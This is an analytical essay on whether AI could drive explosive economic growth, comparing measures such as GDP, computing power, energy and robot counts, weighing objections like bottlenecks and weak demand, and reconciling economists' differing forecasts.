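Input-output tables measure industries in dollars, so they can hide a small step that is hard to expand. For example, powerful heat-resistant magnets need the rare metal dysprosium, which comes mostly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. To get enough of it for a much larger economy, miners might have to process 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths. Similarly, the most advanced chips depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. The series treats the United States as a closed economy, so it effectively assumes that American factories could make any imported part using the methods of the most similar American industry.

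Dysprosium and chip-making machines account for too little spending to affect the calculated growth rate much, even if a shortage of them would hold up all other production. Builders could often substitute larger motors without rare earths, or more chips of older kinds. But the tables can't show how long it would take to find and adopt such substitutes, so the calculated rates are best treated as upper limits on growth with today's methods.

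### Adding up unlike machines

Physical measures avoid the problem of choosing prices only when every industry grows at the same rate, as in the economy with the fastest-growing mix. Tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours and dollars at any year's prices then all grow at the same rate.

During the transition, different parts of the economy grow at different rates, so growth in total output depends on how each part is weighted. If machinery output rose eightfold and everything else stayed the same, total output would rise by about 8% using machinery's present weight of 1.1%, but by about 120% using its 17% weight in the fastest-growing mix. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore gives no single date for the economy's first doubling and uses energy as a stand-in for the economy's overall size, because everything else requires energy. This is a sensible measure of industrial capacity, but it ignores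 what people get from the energy and whether anyone would want that many robots.

Changes in the products themselves cause a similar problem. When the series compared production methods across decades, it could match only 97 of the 398 American industries with counterparts in at least some of the earlier tables. An accountant in 2017 did very different work from one in 1947. If AI also redesigned robots, chips and power stations every few months, counting them would become less informative, and forecasters would again have to decide how much better one machine is than another.

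## What do GDP, computing power and electricity use show so far?

Forecasters already have to decide how much better one AI chip is than another. All the AI chips sold by mid-2026 could together do 2.6 times as many calculations per second as those sold by mid-2025. But Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Li's figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Both growth rates are much higher than GDP growth.

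| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| World real GDP | 2026 (OECD projection) | 3.2% | 22 years |
| US real GDP | 2025 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| US real GDP | July–September 2026, annualised | 4.3% | 16 years |
| US output per hour worked | year to July–September 2026 | 2.4% | 29 years |
| US manufacturing output | since late 2019 | 0.1% | about 700 years |
| Data-centre electricity, worldwide | 2025–30 (IEA projection) | 16% | 4.8 years |
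| Nvidia's revenue | year to August–October 2026 | 103% | 12 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 150% | 9 months |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold to date | year to mid-2026 | 160% | 9 months |
| Capacity of those chips to run AI agents | year to mid-2026 | 360% | 5 months |

### Output and productivity

The 4.3% growth in American GDP is less impressive than it looks, because it is an annualized rate for a single quarter. Output grew by about 1.1% in three months, which would come to 4.3% if it continued for a year. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the figure from a first estimate of 3.4%. Quarterly growth varies a lot. Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows growth of 0.1% at the start of 2025, 4% in the next quarter and 0.2% at the end of the year. Growth has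 averaged 3.1% since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

US productivity, measured as output per hour in businesses outside farming, has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is faster than the 1.5% of the previous 12 years but about the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. AI can't explain all of the faster growth, because this period began three years before ChatGPT came out.

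American factory output has grown by 0.1% a year since late 2019, and output per hour fell slightly over the past year. These figures are only weak evidence against forecasts in which an automated economy doubles every year, because those forecasts depend on robots that don't exist yet.

### Chips and electricity

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI found some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

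Spending has risen nearly as fast. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in three months, about 93% of it from data centres.

Electricity use is growing much more slowly. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, 2026). It projects that they will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026).

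One reason for the gap is that data centres also do much work unrelated to AI. Their electricity use averaged 55 gigawatts in 2025. In January 2026, Epoch AI calculated in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that all the AI chips sold by then would draw a little over 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the server or the building. Newer chips also do more calculations with the same power. The IEA also expects slow grid connections and scarce power equipment to limit growth, so its projection partly reflects how fast it expects utilities to build.

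Data centres use 55 gigawatts, about 0.3% of the 18 terawatts that people use altogether. Even at 16% a year, their growth adds only roughly 0.05 percentage points a year to the growth of world energy use. Rapid growth in a small sector can therefore be as hard to see in total energy use as it is in GDP.

### How AI spending enters GDP

Spending on final goods includes imports, so accountants subtract them to get GDP. This matters a lot for AI because companies in Asia and Mexico make most of the hardware.

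*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) lists the costs of installing a server rack with 72 Nvidia AI chips. The rack costs about $3 million, and the building, electrical systems, cooling and other equipment for it cost about $1.4 million. Land costs a little more, but GDP leaves it out because buying land isn't production. If an American company imports the rack and buys everything else at home, investment rises by $4.4 million and imports rise by $3 million, so American GDP rises by only $1.4 million. Gross world product rises by the full $4.4 million, because one country's import is another's export.

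The true American figure is somewhat higher, since part of the $3 million pays for Nvidia's chip design work in the United States. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy warn that the official figures may miss some of this income if nobody records it as an export of services. Statisticians may also mistake some AI servers for intermediate inputs, which would leave them out of investment.

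Once the rack is running, its effect on GDP depends on who uses it. Cloud companies quoted rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for such a rack in October 2025. If a foreign firm pays the rent, the rent counts as an American export. If an AI company pays it to train a new model, it counts as investment in research. If a carmaker pays it, it is an intermediate cost. If the carmaker then makes the same cars and sells them at the same prices, its value added falls by as much as the cloud company's sales rise, and GDP stays the same. GDP rises only if AI helps the carmaker produce more or better cars, or frees some of its workers to produce something elsewhere.

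At those rents, a fully used rack pays for itself in about a year. Carpinelli and colleagues therefore expect that sales of AI services could soon add about as much to GDP as building data centres has. That is plausible, but it assumes that final users buy a large share of the services and that customers pay the quoted prices. Both assumptions are weak, because there are no data on how sales divide between final users and firms, and large customers usually negotiate discounts. A data centre also adds to GDP growth only while its sales are rising. Once they level off, GDP stays higher but doesn't grow any faster.

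### How much has AI added to American growth?

Estimates of how much AI investment contributed to GDP growth in early 2025 range from about a fifth to nearly all of it. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the increase in demand in the first half of the year. J.P. Morgan estimated that AI-related investment contributed 1.1 percentage points to growth, more than consumer spending did. Goldman Sachs was already more sceptical in March 2025, when it published a note called *Why AI Spending Is Not Boosting GDP*.

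Much of the disagreement is about imports. The investment bank Evercore ISI found that the AI investment boom made up 70% of growth in the first half of 2025 if imports are not subtracted, and far less if they are. Carpinelli and colleagues reached a similar result, then tried a second method that sums the value added by technology industries instead of spending on technology. The table gives contributions to annualised growth in percentage points.

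| | Jan–Mar 2025 | Apr–June 2025 | July–Sept 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | −0.6% | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| Technology investment minus technology imports | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Value added of technology industries | 0.5 | 0.7 | – |
| Consumer spending | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Using the first method, Carpinelli and colleagues estimate the share of growth at around 20% over the nine months, though their quarterly figures imply about 15%. Using the second, they estimate about 40% for the first half of the year. The second estimate is higher partly because it includes sales of computing services as well as the building of the machines.

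These percentages are sensitive to revisions because total growth in the first half of 2025 was small. Brown's chart, which uses later data, shows growth of 0.1% and 4% in those two quarters instead of −0.6% and 3.8%. If the technology industries' contribution stayed the same, that revision alone would cut their share of growth from about 40% to under 30%. Their contribution in percentage points is therefore safer to quote.

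Both methods also include ordinary software and computers, not just AI. However, subtracting every imported computer probably goes too far, because some were laptops for households or stock for warehouses, which GDP records as consumption or inventories rather than business investment. On this evidence, AI probably added a few tenths of a percentage point to American growth in 2025, but it is hard to be more precise.

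The same pattern continued in 2026. Investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% from July to September, and investment in software at 9.6% (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). According to Econbrowser, imports again made the net contribution "more modest". BEA revised that quarter's growth by 0.9 percentage points, more than technology investment's net contribution in any of the three quarters in the table.

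AI's accounting contribution to growth also differs from the growth it caused. Home building shrank at a rate of 3.3% in the same quarter. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributes the decline to data centres drawing resources away from housing, while Wiseman attributes it to high mortgage rates. If Rainey is right, some electricians and concrete would have gone into houses without the AI boom, so AI's actual effect on growth was smaller than its share of spending suggests.

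### More code, but not much more software

Activity and output can grow at different rates even within one industry. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that measured AI's effect on programming at several stages. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

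At the top of that range, programmers did more than twice as much coding for each release as before. We would expect this from the weak-links argument, because somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it, and AI may not have sped up those steps as much. The lack of extra downloads suggests that demand is limited too, since people have only so much time for new apps.

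The study doesn't show that the extra code was worthless. Releases could contain more features or fewer faults, which download counts don't measure, and the counts also exclude programs that firms write for their own use. But a forecast of the software industry's growth based on the amount of code written would have been badly wrong. The same caution applies to the 27-fold annual growth of AI GDP.

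### Acceleration or another semiconductor story?

We should expect a small sector to grow fast in the early years of an economic explosion. But computing also grew fast for most of the past half-century, while computers' share of income stayed small and American growth didn't speed up.

Computing power would grow rapidly in both of these futures, so its growth is not evidence for one over the other. The share of spending that goes to AI is more informative, and so far it is rising. Nvidia's revenue roughly doubled in a year while the computing power sold worldwide grew about 2.5-fold, which suggests that the price of computing power fell by only about a fifth. This comparison is rough because other companies sell AI chips too.

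If Nvidia's revenue doubled three more times, it would reach about $3.7 trillion a year, equal to 12% of American GDP in 2025. Nvidia sells worldwide, so its revenue isn't strictly a share of American GDP, but computers never came close to that scale. A few more years of growth at the present pace would therefore be hard to reconcile with a repeat of the history of semiconductors. If revenue levelled off while computing power kept multiplying, that repeat would look much more likely.

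Even a rising share could mislead for a while, because chip sales depend on what AI companies expect to earn. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that these companies have to order capacity without knowing future demand, and could easily build too much or too little. Spending by households and by firms outside the AI industry is better evidence that the machines are producing something people value. Productivity in the firms that buy AI is also better evidence, but official statistics don't separate those firms from the rest.

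## Which objections to explosive GDP growth also apply to other measures?

Economists have mostly aimed their objections at forecasts of GDP. Erdil and Besiroglu assessed how likely each of nine objections was to stop gross world product (GWP) from growing by 30% in a year if AI could do most or all human work. They rated five as unlikely to stop it: regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, AI systems that people can't trust to work unsupervised, and faulty statistics. They rated the other four as very unlikely to: research that keeps getting harder, a preference for human-made goods, the failure of earlier technologies to speed up growth, and the limits of physics. They still put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even, partly because nobody has been able to test growth models in such extreme conditions.

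The ratings of these objections apply to forecasts of gross world product (GWP). An objection that is strong against a GWP forecast can be irrelevant to a forecast of robots or computing power, and a few objections are stronger against forecasts of physical quantities like these.

### Cheap goods and human-made services

The Baumol effect slows GDP growth because goods that become cheap lose weight in the total. A count of robots or kilowatt-hours has no such weights, so the effect can't cap it. Computing power, one of Ben Jones's examples of the effect, multiplied for decades without speeding up GDP growth.

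The objection about AI's falling share of spending applies to AI-inclusive GDP only if the account combines the AI sector with the human economy. The sector then has a weight like any other industry, and a falling weight limits what it adds to the total. In a separate account for the AI sector, a falling share of human spending reduces what the sector can buy from people but not its measured output.

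A preference for human-made services also limits GDP, though perhaps at a very high level. Suppose people insist that humans do a quarter of all present work, and the elasticity of substitution between this work and everything else is one third. By Erdil and Besiroglu's method, an unlimited supply of everything else would double GDP if everyone stayed in their present jobs. If workers displaced by machines moved into the human-only work, four times as many people would do it, and GDP would rise eightfold. At 30% annual growth, GDP would reach the first limit in less than three years and the second in about eight. Erdil and Besiroglu think 5–10% is a more realistic share for human-only work. At 10%, GDP would rise 32-fold if displaced workers moved into that work.

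This preference doesn't limit the number of machines. In *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) points out that if people kept paying for human teachers and therapists, more income would go to workers, but "the output of every other good is still doubling every year". Cunningham also doubts that the preference is very strong, because people have been replacing local tailors and musicians with factory clothes and recordings for 200 years. Slow-growing new goods, the main element in Trammell's argument, can likewise lower average growth without slowing factory production.

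The objection from history also applies only to GDP. In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu said that the computation used to train AI systems had doubled every six months for a decade, which would be roughly a millionfold increase. Clancy answered that economic growth hadn't accelerated. That is a reason to doubt that GDP will explode, but not a reason to doubt explosive growth in training computation, which has already happened.

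### Slow steps in making machines

A weak link limits every measure if it is part of the supply chain for machines. If robots could do everything except make advanced chips, a shortage of chips would limit the number of robots, the AI sector's output and eventually GDP. If the only job they couldn't do was teaching kindergarten, that might limit GDP but wouldn't limit robot production.

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI down. Many of his examples could hold back GDP but would not constrain a robot factory: crops take time to grow, viewers have only so many hours for films, people like live concerts, and lawyers and plumbers need licences. Some of his other examples would limit growth by every measure: a lack of robots that can do manual work, a shortage of raw materials, or jobs that AI could learn only at the pace of a human apprentice.

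Clancy concedes that no single bottleneck would be enough to prevent explosive growth, and argues instead that many bottlenecks would add up. That argument is more convincing for GDP, which covers everything people buy, than for a supply chain, which involves far fewer activities, but one missing part can stop a whole supply chain.

Besiroglu proposes three tests for a resource that could stop explosive growth. The resource must be vital to the economy, very hard to replace even with much better technology, and so scarce that a huge effort couldn't increase the supply about tenfold. A tenfold increase would support almost nine years of 30% growth. Dysprosium, a rare metal used in heat-resistant magnets, probably fails the second test because larger motors can work without it. ASML's chip-making machines come closer to passing, at least for the few years it might take others to learn to build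 them.

The order in which machines take over work also matters. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if automation raised output 10,000-fold, spread evenly over 80 years, growth would average about 12% a year, too slow to count as explosive. They consider 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible pace, and the same rise over 35 years would average 30% a year. They also expect growth to be concentrated towards the end, when machines take over the last tasks that limit output. If machines could do mining, construction and chip-making long before nursing, the number of machines could start growing explosively decades before GDP did.

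Distrust of AI could have the same effect as slow automation. If AI systems kept making things up or ignoring instructions, firms would need people to make the important decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu say this could plausibly prevent explosive growth if people had to keep a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity was about one third. They calculated an eightfold rise in GDP from the same numbers when they discussed human-made goods, so their more pessimistic conclusion here must depend on the rise taking much longer. Distrust would limit physical measures only if people also had to supervise the mines and factories.

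### Land and energy

Physical measures reach natural limits before the other measures do. Conversable Economist observes that AI won't create more land or natural resources, so energy and physical goods would stay scarce even if everyone had unlimited on-screen entertainment.

Erdil and Besiroglu agree that such limits must end growth eventually, but ask whether they would do so soon enough to prevent an explosion. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If output could grow only in proportion to built-up land, it could still grow 67-fold, which would take 16 years at 30% a year. The limit set by sunlight would allow even more growth.

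They also make a rougher estimate of the chance of a bottleneck, without guessing which resource will run out. World growth sped up about 30-fold after the agricultural era before slow population growth became a new bottleneck. On that record alone, they would give a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold. The record is weak evidence either way, since it contains only one past bottleneck. They think the true chance is substantially lower, because most existing estimates imply that multiplying machines and workers raises output by more than enough for growth to accelerate. Even if some resource became scarce, a fast-growing workforce of AI systems could still bring explosive growth for a time.

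A limit on energy would affect the AI sector's electricity use before it affected the sector's output. Each year, better algorithms get more training out of the same computing power, so output could keep growing for a while on a fixed power supply. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the laws of physics would allow enough computation on Earth for 10¹⁷ simulated workers, more than ten million times the present population, though nobody knows how to build anything close to that.

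GDP could continue to grow after energy use levelled off, if people kept finding more valuable ways to use the same amount of energy. But a shortage of something people particularly want, such as unspoilt beaches, could limit GDP growth much earlier.

### When research gets harder

Many forecasts of explosive growth depend on AI doing research. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that American research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income growing at a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless find that growth accelerates if

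r + b > 1

where r is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%, and b is the percentage by which output rises when the number of machines and AI workers rises by 1%. Bloom's figures imply an r of about 0.32, so b only has to exceed 0.68. If doubling all the machines and AI workers doubles output, b is 1.

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond doubts that either number would stay so high. He expects r to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough. He also compares AI workers to migrant workers in Qatar, who are so numerous that one more adds very little. Cunningham, by contrast, interprets Bloom's evidence as showing that the return to research is low but not that it is falling.

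Hammond also cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who found that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. In 130 years of American data, that amount changed only once, around 1930, after electrification. On this view, AI would increase the annual amount, so the growth rate would jump and then slowly fall as the same amount became a smaller percentage of a larger economy. Hammond thinks the jump could be dramatic but struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30%.

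Diminishing returns to research would make growth less likely to accelerate on any of the measures. They wouldn't necessarily prevent fast growth, because robots can build more robots of the same design. Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar calculation for AI workers, assuming no technological progress at all. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is what it costs to build an AI system that does one person's work, and s is the share of output that the economy saves. At $15,000 per system, saving a fifth of output is enough. At $150,000, the economy would have to save everything. The lower figure comes from a central estimate of how much computation the human brain does, which could easily be ten times too low, and it leaves out robot bodies. But chips also keep getting cheaper, so the calculation becomes more favourable the later such AI arrives.

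This objection applies more to AI GDP than to the other measures, because better algorithms and models account for most of its growth. If algorithms and models stopped improving, real AI GDP would grow roughly as fast as computing power, which tripled in 2025. That would be far below 27-fold growth but still explosive.

### Regulation and slow adoption

Regulation could limit different measures depending on what governments regulate. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that governments could restrict large training runs, forbid AI to work unsupervised in courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to keep data from AI companies. Rules for courts and hospitals would reduce GDP growth and the AI sector's sales without affecting mines or power stations. Restrictions on training would directly limit the AI sector. Clancy mentions planning permission and environmental reviews, which could slow construction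 and therefore growth in every measure.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such restrictions would last. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and the government eventually gave up. Besiroglu adds that the cost of training an AI system to a given standard falls by about 60% a year, so governments would need ever more surveillance to enforce a limit.

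These arguments are stronger for software than for physical production, because a government can find a steelworks or a thousand square kilometres of solar panels more easily than it can find every copy of a program. Physical growth might therefore be easier to regulate than AI itself, unless countries competed to host it.

Hammond thinks that growth fast enough to overcome regulation would also break the institutions behind that regulation, and that Erdil and Besiroglu are implicitly predicting large-scale violations of property rights. They had cited China's growth of 10–15% a year as a precedent, but Hammond replies that China started from a much lower base. His analogy is that people can survive a car accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but not from 60 to 600.

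Even without regulation, customers might take decades to adopt new technology. Cunningham argues that this would delay explosive growth by only a few years. Suppose the economy's potential output doubles every year and actual output closes just 3.5% of the gap each year, a pace that would take 20 years to close half of a fixed gap. Actual output would grow by 10% in the second year, 21% in the third and 37% in the fourth, because the gap becomes so large. The argument's weakness is that potential output keeps doubling however slowly people adopt the technology. If mines and chip factories were slow to adopt it too, potential output would grow more slowly.

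### Who would buy the robots?

Falling expenditure shares don't directly limit the number of robots, but somebody has to want what the robots make. Hammond asks whether a fallen tree adds anything to GDP if nobody is there to buy the lumber. Hammond argues that if machine owners spent all their income on more machines, production would outpace consumption and profits would collapse, leaving the equivalent of China's empty "ghost cities".

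Davidson put a version of this problem to Vollrath in their exchange about the Open Philanthropy report. He imagined robots that could mine raw materials and build robot factories without human help. They could not provide some services, such as haircuts, massages and the work of priests. For others, such as butlering, extra robots would only get in the way. People might build enough robots for their immediate needs and then stop, or they might build an enormous number to do medical research, because people will pay a lot for better health.

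Vollrath had doubted that a family could use an endless number of robot servants, but accepted that medical research was different. People always want more health, perhaps even more as they grow richer, because a comfortable life gives them more reason to stay alive. He could imagine people continuing to build robots for research, or letting the robots "produce themselves ad infinitum". He had already agreed that military rivalry could also sustain demand.

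Both exceptions could raise GDP as well as the number of robots, because GDP includes weapons that governments buy and research that firms invest in. Whether GDP would grow as fast as the number of robots again depends on whether weapons and research kept their share of spending.

A simple calculation shows how much weak demand might slow the robots themselves. Suppose robots could multiply by 80% a year if their owners reinvested everything. The owners want a return of at least 5%, measured in something robots can't provide, such as haircuts. Someone who reinvests one robot has 1.8 robots a year later, so the price of a robot in haircuts can fall by as much as 42% a year before reinvesting stops being worthwhile. If the number of haircuts stays constant, robots multiply each year by a factor of

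(1.8 ÷ 1.05)^e

where e is the elasticity of substitution between haircuts and what robots make. With an elasticity of 0.5, the number of robots grows by 31% a year. With 0.3 it grows by 18%, and with 0.1 by about 5%. In all of these cases robots' share of spending shrinks, so GDP growth falls towards zero, the growth rate of haircuts. Demand has to be extremely weak to bring the growth of robots down to ordinary rates. If people wanted only a fixed quantity of what robots make, however, building would stop once they had it.

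Firms can provide demand for a while by reinvesting, and GDP counts a robot they buy to build other robots as investment. But most investors buy a machine for what it will eventually earn, so at some point they need customers who want something other than machines. This wouldn't apply to owners who wanted power or size for its own sake.

AI systems could also become customers. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI systems could own property and decide what to buy, their preferences would help set prices, and they might not care whether a human had made something. GWP itself could then grow explosively even if people had all they wanted.

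Some demand for machines would not make anyone better off. Clancy imagines rival advertisers using AI systems in an arms race. Each firm would have to keep up with the others, so the computing power they used could multiply for years. GDP would hardly change, because advertising is an intermediate cost.

Vollrath has also argued that people could use better technology to consume fewer resources. Suppose AI-guided machines that kill weeds with lasers made farmland ten times as productive. The world already grows enough food for everyone, so farmers could grow the same amount on a tenth of the land. This objection can be stronger against physical measures than against GDP, since GDP could still grow if people spent the money they saved on something else.

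### The LessWrong exchange

A debate on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, was partly about whether GDP was worth arguing over. It began with the post *On Not Feeling the AGI*, which described very high growth as plausible as long as AI stayed under control, and discussed objections to Epoch AI's GATE model. In the comments, a critic complained that the post had left out the most convincing objection, the Baumol effect.

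The critic's larger complaint was that people treat doubts about explosive growth as doubts about AI. The critic called whether growth will be explosive "a poor proxy" for whether AI will transform the economy. AI might change life so much that economic growth no longer meant anything. It might be able to supply 100 times what people consume now, but people wouldn't have the time or attention to enjoy it. AI systems might also trade with one another in a parallel economy that people cared little about and statisticians had to filter out of GDP. The critic thought people should debate these changes directly and work out the growth rate afterwards.

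A defender of the forecasts replied that the Baumol effect is what happens when some part of the economy is a bottleneck, so sceptics should name the bottleneck and say how tight it is. Without those details, the same argument could have persuaded people in farming societies that 3% growth was impossible. The defender also imagined a world with 100,000 times as many people, where the extra people consumed nothing and needed no offices. The defender expected very fast growth in that world because every sector would advance at once. This is a good reply to the claim that some sectors would have to stand still, but it is less convincing about demand, since only the original population would be buying anything.

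The defender then said that the critic's point about GDP, even if right, "isn't a crux for the vast majority of arguments" that depend on explosive growth. In the defender's example, AI might soon build vast computing power and even a Dyson sphere, a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, while GDP grew slowly because people spent their money on education and personal services. Someone worried about the military power of AI, for instance, would have just as much reason to worry.

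Coey (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the economists' side. Coey calls the question of whether total growth stagnates mostly a distraction, because AI could transform large parts of the economy and make people much better off even if total growth is slow.

A third commenter agreed that GDP was misleading but wanted a short phrase for the kind of future GDP is supposed to describe. The commenter recalled that when someone predicted when solar panels would cover 1% of the Earth's land, the listener assumed the speaker had misplaced a decimal point. With the plastic panels described in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, 1% of the land would supply about 60 terawatts, more than three times what the world uses now.

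Many economists would say that a Dyson sphere isn't economic growth unless someone values what it provides. Hammond gives the example of planets made of diamond, which contribute nothing to GDP while nobody can use them. If people could reach them, diamonds would become as cheap as sand. Similarly, if a billionaire sent robots to make Mars habitable, most people's living standards wouldn't rise. Hammond still expects an "intelligence explosion" and a future that looks radically different from the present.

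The economists are right that a count of machines doesn't measure whether anyone is better off. That is a reason not to call an increase in the count economic growth, but it isn't evidence that there will be few machines. Machines that nobody values can still take up land and electricity, and an army of robots is dangerous regardless of how much it adds to GDP.

### Objection by objection

The table assumes that AI and robots can do nearly all work, apart from any exception named in the first column.

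| Objection | Real GDP | AI sector's own output | Robots, energy and computing power | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap goods lose expenditure share | Limits it | No limit | No direct limit | People can't easily replace the goods that improve slowly |
| A slow step in making machines, power or chips | Limits it | Limits it | Limits them | Nobody finds a substitute or a faster method |
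| People prefer human-made services | Limits it, perhaps after years of fast growth | No limit | No limit | Humans remain the only consumers |
| New goods grow slowly | Can limit it | No limit | No limit | Such goods keep appearing and take most spending |
| People have enough of what machines make | Limits it | Slows it | Slows or stops them | Health research, rivalry and AI buyers don't fill the gap |
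| People work less | Limits it only while their work is essential | Little effect | Little effect | Machines don't need human workers |
| People use better technology to save resources | Limits it if they don't spend the savings | Little effect | Can reduce them | People want less land and energy, not more output |
| Regulation | Limits it | Limits it | Limits them | Rules cover the relevant activity, and countries cooperate |
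| Scarce land and energy | Limits it eventually | Limits it later than energy use | Limits them first | How much output people can get from each unit |
| Research gets harder | Prevents acceleration | Slows it most | Prevents acceleration | Copying existing machines isn't fast enough by itself |
| Automation is slow, or people don't trust AI | Delays it | Delays it | Delays them only if mining, building or chip-making is affected | Which tasks people keep |
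| Statistics are faulty | Hides growth | Can hide or exaggerate growth | Little effect | Agencies fail to adapt |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | Reason for doubt | Little bearing | Computing power has already exploded | AI resembles those technologies |

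## How much do forecasters disagree because they measure different things?

Dietrich Vollrath put the chance of explosive growth at about 0% for gross world product (GWP) and perhaps 20% for productivity, so the choice of measure can change one person's answer. If different measures also explain the dispute between economists and AI researchers, the two groups' forecasts should move much closer together once both predict the same quantity.

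### How far apart the forecasts are

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) lists 14 forecasts made between March 2023 and September 2025. In ten of them, AI adds between 0.07 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. The two highest are a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, with total growth of 18%, and Epoch AI's GATE model, with total growth of 30%. At rates this high, there is little difference between total growth and the amount AI adds.

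People at AI companies often give high figures too. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and that the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, told people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. OODA Loop takes this to mean growth of 100% a year, but the phrase doesn't specify how long each doubling takes or which measure of the economy doubles. Two doublings in the decade would require growth of only about 15% a year.

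### Matching the units

Many of these forecasts are about productivity. Some use labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. Others use total factor productivity, which counts equipment as well as labour and so doesn't rise just because firms give each worker more machines.

| Forecast | What it measures | Figure | AI it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu, 2024 | US total factor productivity | 0.71% in total over ten years | Does 4.6% of tasks |
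| OECD, 2024 | US total factor productivity | 0.25–0.6 points a year for ten years | Cuts costs by 30% on the tasks it helps with |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | US labour productivity | 1.5 points a year for ten years | Replaces up to a quarter of current work, without robots |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | GDP | 18% a year | Does every task within 20 years |

Much of the gap between the moderate forecasts closes when they are put in the same units. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) contrasts Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points with OECD models that "barely break 0.5%". But the OECD economists also converted their range to labour productivity, the measure Goldman uses, which gives 0.4 to 0.9 points. Their 2025 update gives 0.4 to 1.3 points for countries that specialise in work AI can help with, such as the United States. Part of the remaining difference may be due to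 timing, because Goldman's ten-year period begins only once firms have widely adopted AI.

Some forecasts are also less independent than they look. Cunningham's list includes the Bank for International Settlements' forecast of 2.5 points a year. The bank's economists assumed a productivity gain of 1.5 points, based partly on Goldman's forecast, and calculated its effect on GDP.

The widest gap between forecasts grows when both use the same units. Shenk describes a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu's and Korinek's forecasts, which is 18 divided by 0.71. But Acemoglu's 0.71% is the gain in total factor productivity over ten years, while Korinek's 18% applies to every year. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate that a gain in total factor productivity eventually raises labour productivity by about one and a half times as much. On that basis, Acemoglu's estimate comes to roughly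 0.1 points of GDP growth a year. AI adds about 16 points a year in Korinek and Suh's scenario, which is around 150 times as much.

Differences in geographic coverage explain little of this disagreement. Davidson's 30% threshold applies to the world, while most of the economists' forecasts cover single countries or regions, but the world economy now grows only about one percentage point a year faster than the US economy. Catch-up by poorer countries could widen that difference, but not to nearly 16 points without a huge change in technology.

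### What the forecasters assume about AI

Acemoglu's estimate is best read as a forecast for the AI of its time. He used estimates that language models could help with 20% of American work tasks, and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves an average of 27% of labour costs on each of these tasks, and labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving is about 0.7%.

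The 20% describes roughly what GPT-4 could do with extra software built around it, so the calculation is little help in predicting the effects of today's much more capable AI, or of robots that could do every job. The small share of tasks would have kept the forecast low whatever else Acemoglu assumed. If those tasks make up 4.6% of costs, even an unlimited supply of them would make the economy only about 5% bigger, according to Jones and Tonetti's weak-links formula with an elasticity of 0.5. Korinek and Suh assume that machines do all tasks, which accounts for most of the difference between the two forecasts.

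Shenk traces the whole range of forecasts to three assumptions, none of which is about measurement:

- **Which tasks AI can learn.** Acemoglu expects AI to struggle with work such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers, where success depends on context and is hard to judge. Korinek sees difficulty as a continuous scale that AI keeps climbing.
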